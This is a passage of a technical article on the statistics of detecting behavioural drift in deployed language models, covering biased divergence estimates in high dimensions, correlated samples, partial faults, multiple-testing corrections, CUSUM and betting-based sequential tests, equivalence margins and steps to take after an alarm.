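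The improved estimate takes little extra computing because a model already computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary. But an outsider who receives only a few logprobs cannot compute the full sum.

Neither estimate has the upward bias of estimates based on counts. If two models are identical, every log ratio is zero apart from rounding, so even a small sample gives a result of about zero. More responses make the estimate of a real change more precise.

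### Too many dimensions for a covariance matrix

Activations raise the same problem as a large vocabulary, with dimensions in place of tokens. A set of $n$ activation vectors can vary around its average in at most $n-1$ directions. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, some directions will therefore have no variance in the sample, and any statistic that divides by the variance in each direction will divide by zero.

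An accurate covariance estimate needs many more samples than dimensions. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With four times as many samples as dimensions, or about 16,000 for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variances along the eigenvectors of the estimated covariance matrix will still range from about 0.25 to 2.25.

These errors inflate the Fréchet distance, which compares covariance matrices as well as means. If all $d$ dimensions are independent with variance 1, the squared distance between two samples from an unchanged model averages about

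$$\frac{d^2}{4}\left(\frac1n + \frac1m\right)$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 activations in each window, this is about 84. A real change that moved the mean of every dimension by a tenth of a standard deviation would add only 41.

Most research on this bias concerns image generators, which people often compare using the Fréchet distance between features of real and generated images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports a case where the estimate seemed to be falling towards zero but was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images. It also proves that no unbiased estimator of this distance exists. The squared MMD between the same features has a simple unbiased estimator, whose standard deviation shrinks quickly even in small samples.

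In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out how fast the error falls as the sample grows, assuming the data follow a multivariate normal distribution and one of the two distributions is already known. The worst-case bias of the usual estimate is proportional to $d^2/n$, so the number of samples must grow with the square of the dimension to keep that bias from rising. For 4,096 dimensions, $d^2$ is about 17 million. The random variation around the bias is much smaller, which suggests correcting the bias instead of collecting millions of samples.

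Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed how to do this. The bias is close to $K/n$ for some constant $K$, so they computed the distance at 15 sample sizes, fitted a straight line against $1/n$, and read off the value at $1/n = 0$. A simpler version by Chen, Li and colleagues splits $N$ samples into two parts and combines their estimates:

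$$\hat d = 2\,\hat d_{2N/3} - \hat d_{N/3}$$

Suppose the true distance is 5, $K$ is 100,000 and there are 30,000 samples, split into parts of 20,000 and 10,000. The larger part gives an estimate of about $5 + 100{,}000/20{,}000 = 10$, and the smaller part gives about $5 + 100{,}000/10{,}000 = 15$. The combined estimate is $2 \times 10 - 15 = 5$.

This correction lowers the required number of samples from the order of $d^2$ to the order of $d^{3/2}$, or about 260,000 for 4,096 dimensions. More elaborate corrections reduce it further. On ImageNet pictures, one of the new methods was about as accurate with 10,000 samples as the straight-line method with 50,000. In some cases, the uncorrected estimate was still noticeably too high with 300,000 samples.

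Even at a fixed sample size, the bias can differ between models because $K$ depends on the model. Chong and Forsyth trained two image generators with the same architecture and found that their ranking depended on the number of samples. In monitoring, an update that spreads out the activations could change both the bias and the true distance. A null test on the old model still gives a valid alarm threshold at that sample size, but subtracting its result from a later measurement doesn't reliably give the size of the change.

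The most practical remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions before estimating the divergence. Rabanser and colleagues reduced their images to 32 dimensions for most methods. For the small photographs, 32 principal components kept roughly 80% of the variance. They fitted the reduction on training images and compared other images, so that the fit could not adapt to chance features of the test samples. With 32 independent dimensions and 10,000 samples in each window, the bias of the squared Fréchet distance falls to about 0.05, while a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in each dimension adds 0.32.

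Reducing the dimensions can hide drift, because the model may change in a direction that the reduction discards. Principal components keep the directions with the most variance, which may include rogue dimensions unless the operator standardises each dimension first. The operator can also choose directions in advance, as in the trait projections, or use random ones, which are less likely to miss a change entirely if it is spread across many directions.

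*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents DriftLens, which detects drift by measuring distances between distributions of a classifier's internal representations. DriftLens did better than earlier methods in 15 of 17 cases, and its estimates had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the actual course of the drift. It also describes the drift separately for each label. This helps with diagnosis, but with ten equally common labels, each distance is estimated from a tenth of the samples and has ten times the bias.

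With a fixed probe set, the operator can often use paired differences instead of the covariance matrix. If the model has not changed, these differences are zero apart from rounding error.

### Tokens and paraphrases are not independent samples

All of these sample sizes assume independent measurements. The tokens of one response are not independent, because they share a prompt and a context, and neither are the answers to six paraphrases of one question. If measurements come in groups of $b$, and two measurements from the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is larger than for independent measurements by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

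$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (b-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (b-1)\rho}$$

Suppose an operator has 30 questions with six paraphrases each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 3.5, so the 180 answers contain as much information as 51 independent ones. Detecting the fall from 90% to 80% would take about 700 answers in each window instead of 200. If the operator ignored the correlation and used the ordinary 5% threshold, the test would raise a false alarm about 29% of the time.

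Even a small correlation between tokens of the same response matters when responses are long. With 200 responses of 500 tokens each and a correlation of $\rho = 0.02$, the design effect is about 11, so the 100,000 tokens provide as much information as about 9,100 independent ones. A response of any length provides at most as much information as $1/\rho$ independent tokens, or 50 in this case. Collecting more responses will therefore usually help more than collecting longer ones.

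The operator can estimate the design effect from the reference window by dividing the observed variance of the group averages by the variance expected if the answers were independent. If single answers have a variance of 0.16, the averages of six independent answers would have a variance of 0.027. An observed variance of 0.093 would mean a design effect of 3.5.

When the operator asks the same questions in both windows and compares each question with itself, differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Several fresh answers to one question then provide independent evidence about whether the model's answers to that question have changed. They are weaker evidence about other questions, because an update may affect some questions much more than others. Kaplan counted questions rather than paraphrases for this reason, and having only 30 questions is part of why his minimum detectable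 drifts were so large.

Resampling by prompt takes care of these correlations without a formula:

1. From a set of $K$ questions, draw $K$ at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take all its paraphrases and answers from both windows.
3. Recompute the difference between the windows.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% confidence interval.

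Bootstrapping suits differences in rates or average scores. It works badly for PSI and other divergences calculated from counts, because each resampling adds sampling error and pushes the estimate up again. With live traffic, the operator should resample whole conversations, or keep all of each user's conversations together if some users send many requests. A permutation test should likewise move whole conversations between the windows, never single tokens.

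### Faults that affect only some requests

If a fault affects a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests, the average of any score changes by $\varepsilon$ times as much as it would if the fault affected all of them. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so it grows by a factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$. This factor is $1/0.16^2 \approx 39$ at 16%, the largest share of requests that Anthropic's routing error affected, and 15,625 at 0.8%.

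Suppose a fault lowers the share of correct answers from 90% to 80% on the requests it affects. If it affects every request, about 200 answers in each window are enough to detect it. If it affects 16% of requests, the overall share falls only to 88.4%, and multiplying 200 by the factor of 39 gives 7,800 answers. The actual requirement is about 5,900, because the measured share varies less between samples when the true share is near 90% than when it is near 80%. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the test needs more than two million answers in each window.

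Rabanser and colleagues found the same difficulty with images. Their best method, which tested the class probabilities, detected 61% of shifts from 50 images when all eligible images were altered. When a tenth of them were altered, it detected 54% from 1,000 images and only 66% from 10,000. The increase in sample size needed for similar detection rates was smaller than the factor of 100 that the formula predicts for a tenth. These rates are averages over many kinds of alteration. Some were so strong that a few altered images were enough to detect them, while others were so weak that the method often missed them even with the largest sample.

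Operators need fewer answers than the formula gives in two situations. The first is when a fault affects every request on one server and they have recorded which server handled each request. Detecting the fault then takes only about 200 answers from that server and 200 from the others. The second is when a fault causes a symptom that a healthy model never shows. If a fault puts Thai characters into 5% of the English answers it affects, and it affects 16% of requests, then 0.8% of all answers contain them. A search through 375 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of answers this search needs grows with $1/\varepsilon$, not $1/\varepsilon^2$.

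The table compares the sample sizes needed for different signals. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are for 80% power in a single test at the 5% significance level.

| Signal and change | Samples in each window | Assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored answers, fall from 90% to 80% | 200 answers | Independent answers | Two-proportion test |
| The same, with six paraphrases per question | 700 answers | Correlation of 0.5, different questions in each window | Design effect |
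| The same, with 16% of requests affected | 5,900 answers | Independent answers | Two-proportion test |
| Counts in ten categories, PSI of 0.10 | 310 responses | At least 5 expected in each category | Chi-squared law in Ba |
| Generated text, altered precision or a watermark | 250 completions | 25 prompts, up to 50 tokens each, median power of 77% | Gao and colleagues |
| Log ratios of sampled tokens, KL of 0.02 measured to within 10% | 10,000 responses | Access to both models' probabilities for those tokens | Simple estimate in Amini and colleagues |
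| Full next-token distributions, same KL and precision | 100 responses | KL varies between responses as much as its mean | Improved estimate in Amini and colleagues |
| Uncorrected Fréchet distance, 4,096 dimensions | On the order of 17 million activations | Normal distribution, known reference | Chen, Li and colleagues |
| The same, reduced to 32 dimensions | On the order of 1,000 activations | The change also affects the remaining dimensions | Chen, Li and colleagues |

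## How can real drift be told from noise when checks are repeated?

An operator who runs a test at the 5% level every hour gets about $0.05 \times 8{,}760 = 438$ false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Testing activations at 20 token positions in each of 32 layers takes 640 tests, which give about 32 false alarms per round. If a service changes 12 times a year and the hourly test detects every change, 97% of the alarms are still false.

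These figures assume that the alarm threshold accounts for all the variation an unchanged service produces. If it accounts for only some of that variation, there will be even more false alarms.

### Measuring the noise floor

A null test covers only the sources of variation that differ between its two samples. Suppose the average score in a window has a standard deviation of 1 point from sampling, 1 from the choice of server, 1 from the time of day and 0.5 from the scorer. Two samples taken back to back on one server and scored together differ only through sampling. Their difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which gives a 5% threshold of 2.8. The difference between two ordinary windows has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so it exceeds that threshold 28% of the time.

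| Source of variation | How to include it in the null test |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Collect independent responses with different random seeds |
| Batching | Send the prompts during both quiet and busy periods |
| Server instance | Use the same mix of machines and chips as normal traffic |
| Time of day | Spread the samples over different hours and at least one full week |
| Scorer | Score each sample in a separate run |

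The effect of batching is hard to predict. Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with larger batches. A retitled version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), reports that the probability of the leading token varied less. An operator should therefore measure the noise at the loads the service carries. The evidence on time of day is also mixed. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's average results on a data-analysis task were fairly stable over five days, although responses were faster at the weekend.

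A change in scoring can look like large drift even when the model's responses have not changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, rescored the same responses with a different rule for extracting the final answer, and one model's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A scoring change like this needs a new reference and is not part of the noise floor.

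Setting a threshold for drift takes many null comparisons, in which an unchanged model is compared with itself. About ten of 200 such comparisons should exceed a 5% threshold. If the samples are spread over weeks, the model may have had small updates in that time, which would inflate the noise floor. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, warns that variation between versions and dates can look like noise. The operator can check for this by plotting the null differences against the time between samples. If the differences keep growing as the gap lengthens, part of the supposed noise is probably drift.

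### A study of repeated queries

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measured how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Nicholson calls this "baseline behavioural drift", though it is closer to a noise floor. He queried gpt-4o-mini through OpenAI's API and ran Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. The larger prompt set had 100 prompts with 30 runs each, and the smaller had 25 prompts with 20 runs each. The prompts covered open-ended summaries, open-ended advice, and requests with light, stylistic or strict constraints.

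The unique fraction is the number of different answers divided by the number of runs. Jaccard similarity is the number of words two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Temperature and prompts | gpt-4o-mini: unique fraction | gpt-4o-mini: Jaccard | Llama 3.1 8B: unique fraction | Llama 3.1 8B: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, identical | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| 0, reworded | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
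| 0, previous answer fed back | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.7, identical | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 0.7, reworded | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The unique fraction does not support Nicholson's conclusion that gpt-4o-mini gives a different output about a quarter of the time at temperature zero. With 30 runs, a unique fraction of 0.24 means about seven different answers. Two randomly chosen runs would differ 37% of the time if one answer came up 24 times and the other six once each, but 89% of the time if all seven were about equally common.

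The result for Llama is puzzling. Nicholson used fixed seeds and a batch size of 1, so the answers to each prompt should have been identical under Thinking Machines Lab's explanation of nondeterminism, giving a unique fraction of 0.03 to 0.05. The measured fraction was 0.09, which corresponds to two or three different answers per prompt.

At temperature 0.7, almost every answer is unique, so the unique fraction can hardly rise and would miss a change that made the answers more varied. Jaccard similarity can still rise or fall. At temperature zero, rewording the prompts more than doubled the unique fraction for both models, which is a good reason to keep the wording identical in the reference and current windows.

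### Correcting for many tests at once

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With eight tests at an overall level of 5%, a test is significant only if its p-value is at most $0.05/8 = 0.00625$. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across the eight tests at or below 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes. It sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

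$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{K}\,\alpha$$

and reports the first $k$. The table applies both corrections to eight layers.

| Layer | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | Reported | Reported |
| 28 | 0.008 | 0.0125 | – | Reported |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.01875 | – | Reported |
| 16 | 0.024 | 0.025 | – | Reported |
| 32 | 0.030 | 0.03125 | – | Reported |
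| 12 | 0.045 | 0.0375 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.04375 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.05 | – | – |

Without correction, six layers would count as changed. Layer 20 exceeds its own limit, but the procedure still reports it because layer 32, further down the list, meets its limit.

Neighbouring layers usually move together, so Bonferroni remains valid but becomes too strict. If all eight layers always gave the same p-value, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.6% instead of the permitted 5%. Ba recommends Benjamini–Hochberg for monitoring many features and states its guarantee for independent tests. The guarantee also holds for common forms of positive correlation. To make it hold for any correlation, a stricter version divides $\alpha$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$, which is about 7 for 640 tests.

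Correlation also makes false alarms cluster. If all 640 activation tests were perfectly correlated, an uncorrected 5% test would give no false alarms in 95% of rounds and 640 in the rest, still an average of 32 per round. A permutation test on the largest standardised difference across all layers and positions avoids both problems. Each shuffle moves whole responses between the windows, which preserves the correlation between layers, so the threshold is no stricter than necessary.

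For hourly checks, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below $0.05/8{,}760 = 0.0000057$ to keep the chance of a false alarm over a year at 5%. A difference would have to reach 4.5 standard errors instead of 2, and detecting the same change with 80% power would take 3.7 times as many samples. A permutation test would need at least 175,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

### Adding up evidence over time

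Testing each hour separately discards the evidence from earlier hours. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as change-point detection, in which a statistic accumulates over time and triggers an alarm when it first passes a threshold. The average run length is the expected number of checks before a false alarm. For independent tests it is $1/\alpha$, or 20 hours for an hourly test at the 5% level.

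The best-known method of this kind is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Let $z_t$ be the latest measurement minus the reference average, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of such measurements when nothing has changed. To detect increases, the operator computes

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds $h$. The allowance $k$ is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. A second sum, with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$, detects decreases. In this example, $k = 0.5$, $h = 4$, and the model changes after hour 4.

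| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_t$ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| $C_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The alarm goes off at hour 9, although no single hour would have been significant at the 5% level. The sum was last at zero in hour 2, so the usual estimate puts the start of the change at hour 3, two hours too early.

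A higher $h$ means fewer false alarms but slower detection. These are approximate averages for an upward CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and a shift of one standard deviation.

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, $h = 4$ | 340 hours | 8 hours |
| CUSUM, $h = 5$ | 940 hours | 10 hours |
| CUSUM, $h = 7.2$ | 8,600 hours | 15 hours |
| Single hour above 3.7 | 8,600 hours | 270 hours |

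Increasing the time between false alarms from two weeks to a year delays detection by only about seven hours. At the same false-alarm rate, testing each hour separately would take 11 days to find the change. Testing each hour separately is slightly faster for a very large shift, such as five standard deviations, so an operator can run both methods.

CUSUM needs an accurate reference. If the reference average is too low by $\sigma/4$, the time between false alarms at $h = 7.2$ falls from about a year to 20 days. A reference made from 16 hourly measurements has a standard error of $\sigma/4$. Correlation between successive measurements also causes extra false alarms.

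### Thresholds for overlapping windows

Many detectors compare a fixed reference with a sliding window. Successive windows share most of their data, which complicates the average run length. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) points out that with a constant threshold, a false alarm is most likely when the first window fills and less likely later.

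One way to control false alarms across repeated checks is to simulate many streams of measurements by resampling the reference data. The method sets the first threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the simulated streams exceeds it, removes those streams, and repeats this with the remaining streams to set the threshold for each later step. With a window of $W$ measurements, the threshold stops changing after $W$ steps. The chance of a false alarm is then the same at every step, however long the detector has run without one.

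In experiments with target run lengths (the average number of steps before a false alarm) of 128 to 1,024 steps, two earlier methods missed the target by 19% to 25% on average, while the new method missed it by about 1%. In a test on medical images with a target of 5,000 steps, the detector raised a false alarm after 4,949 steps on average and detected a real change after 53.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

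Looking at accumulating data repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result also inflates the error rate. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a test at the 5% level, applied at five points during 200 tosses of a fair coin, wrongly rejected fairness in 16.5% of cases. Testing by betting avoids this. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the model has changed, at odds that would be fair if it had not. Ville's inequality says that if the model hasn't changed, the chance of the wealth $W_t$ ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$:

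$$P\big(\sup_t W_t \ge 1/\alpha\big) \le \alpha$$

At the 5% level, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20, and the tester may check it after every response.

Suppose the old and new versions answer the same prompts, and the tester bets only when exactly one of them refuses. The tester's wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if the new version refuses and by 0.6 if the old one does. If the model hasn't changed, both outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the wealth does not grow on average. If the new version refused in each of the first nine bets, the wealth would reach $1.4^9 = 20.7$, enough to trigger the alarm. If the old version refused in one of those nine and the new version in all the other bets, the alarm would come at the twelfth bet.

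*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to language models. A small neural network learns from past scores how to bet on the next ones. The researchers removed the safety training from three open-weight models and scored the toxicity of the responses. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of even the mildest changes within 2,000 prompts. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself, but these comparisons varied only the random seed.

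*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared several methods on streams of scores from a language model used as a judge. A z-test repeated after every observation raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A betting test did so on 3% of them. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% and 3%, but it detected a real change of judge model in only 8% and 40% of runs, compared with 97% and 83% for the betting test.

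*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) notes that betting tests often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed. They can also be slow to detect a late change, because losing bets may have reduced the wealth to almost nothing by then. To reduce this delay, an operator can start a new test each month. False alarms then average at most $12 \times 0.05 = 0.6$ a year.

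### Is the change large enough to matter?

A betting test that runs long enough will detect almost any lasting difference, including one caused by a new type of chip. Richter and colleagues therefore add a tolerance $\varepsilon$ by dividing each payoff by $e^{\varepsilon}$, so that the wealth tends to grow only if the difference exceeds $\varepsilon$. They set $\varepsilon$ by measuring a change they considered harmless. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama 3's results under two sampling settings, 0.0038, and for translation, the effect of adding examples to the prompt, about 0.0072.

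*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader scale. It compares the log probabilities that two models give to each of 10,000 texts, which average 972 bytes, and estimates the divergence between the models from how much the difference varies across the texts.

| Comparison | Estimated KL, bits per byte |
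|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Same model trained with different random seeds | About 0.1 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.40 (median) |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 (median) |
| Before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 (median) |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pair from all types | 2.2 (median) |

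These numbers are more useful for ranking changes than for measuring KL divergence. The estimate is half the variance of the log ratio, $\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}[\ln P(x) - \ln Q(x)]$, which approximates KL only when the log ratio varies little. A value of 0.40 bits per byte implies a standard deviation of about 23 in the log ratio of a whole text, which is far too large for the approximation to hold. The quantisation figures also look too high, given that Zhu and colleagues' rank test could not distinguish two 8-bit models from the originals.

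An operator can still use the scale by computing the same statistic on the same texts. A value of 0.02 would be typical of a short stretch of late training, and a value of 0.4 would be typical of fine-tuning. Kishino and colleagues found that other random samples from the same collection gave similar values, but they did not test other kinds of text. A KL divergence averaged over token positions on the operator's own prompts can't be compared with these values.

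### Reporting "no drift"

A non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small. Ba advises against interpreting one unless the test had at least 80% power to detect the smallest change that matters. A direct way to support a claim of "no drift" is an equivalence test. The operator declares a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points of accuracy, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within it. This is the same as passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a margin of ±2 points, there are four possible results:

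| 90% interval for the change in accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.9 to +0.7 | No drift larger than 2 points |
| −1.6 to −0.4 | A real change, but within the margin |
| −3.1 to +1.2 | Inconclusive |
| −5.0 to −2.6 | A drop larger than the margin |

*NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, gives an example of the second result. Four models' scores differed significantly between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, which was within the declared margin of 10. A margin that wide would be of little use for detecting drift, since an operator would want to know about a 5-point drop.

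If both versions answer the same questions, the sample size depends on $p_d$, the share of questions that one version gets right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that a margin of 2 points at a typical $p_d$ of 14% requires 2,164 questions for 80% power. That number gives only 60% power, because the estimate can miss the margin on either side. If the true change is zero, the correct formula is

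$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\, p_d}{m^2}$$

which gives about 3,000 questions. Halving the margin quadruples the number. For a divergence, which cannot be negative, the operator needs only a 95% upper confidence limit below the margin.

People seldom declare a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a margin declared in advance.

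### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to repeat the measurement on fresh samples. Requiring a second independent result at the 5% level would reduce the 438 false alarms a year to about 22. If each test has 80% power, only 64% of real changes pass both, but collecting four times as many samples for the second test brings this back to almost 80%. The operator should retest immediately, in case the fault is brief, and again later on other servers. Fresh samples also give a less biased estimate of the change's size. If the true change is one standard error, the measurements that trigger an alarm for an increase overstate it by a factor of about 2.5 on average. Outsiders may have no way to confirm a change except by retesting, since none of the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted confirmed one.

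Next, the operator should rule out the scorer and the requests as causes. Li keeps a fixed set of answers with human scores and has the current judge score them repeatedly. A change in the product cannot affect these answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 such answers, one re-scored for every five new items, Li's procedure correctly attributed the shift to a stricter judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another. With only 50 answers, re-scored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed the shift to the product in most runs with a simulated change of judge. After an alarm, an operator can run the same check immediately by re-scoring stored responses. Rerunning the probe set, or comparing rates within each type of request, shows whether a change in the input mix caused the alarm.

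The operator can then locate the change. Ba recommends reporting each category's contribution along with the p-value and a confidence interval for the size. Suppose refusals rise from 5% to 10% of responses, answers with code fall from 60% to 58%, and other answers fall from 35% to 32%. PSI is 0.038, and refusals account for 91% of it. The same breakdown by prompt, token position, layer and server can suggest a cause:

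| Where the difference appears | What to check first |
|---|---|
| On one server | Its configuration and hardware |
| In new responses, but not in logits on stored text | Temperature and the code that selects tokens |
| Slightly, on nearly all prompts | Quantisation, new hardware or general retraining |
| Mainly on one subject | Narrow fine-tuning or new instructions in the system prompt |
| Only near the end of responses | Length limits and stopping rules |

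When the input text is identical, a layer's activations depend only on the weights up to and including that layer. If layers 1 to 19 match apart from rounding and layer 20 does not, the first altered weights are in layer 20. The same pattern should also appear on new samples.

The operator should declare a margin before testing behaviour on both the affected requests and a representative sample, using the reasoning settings users have.
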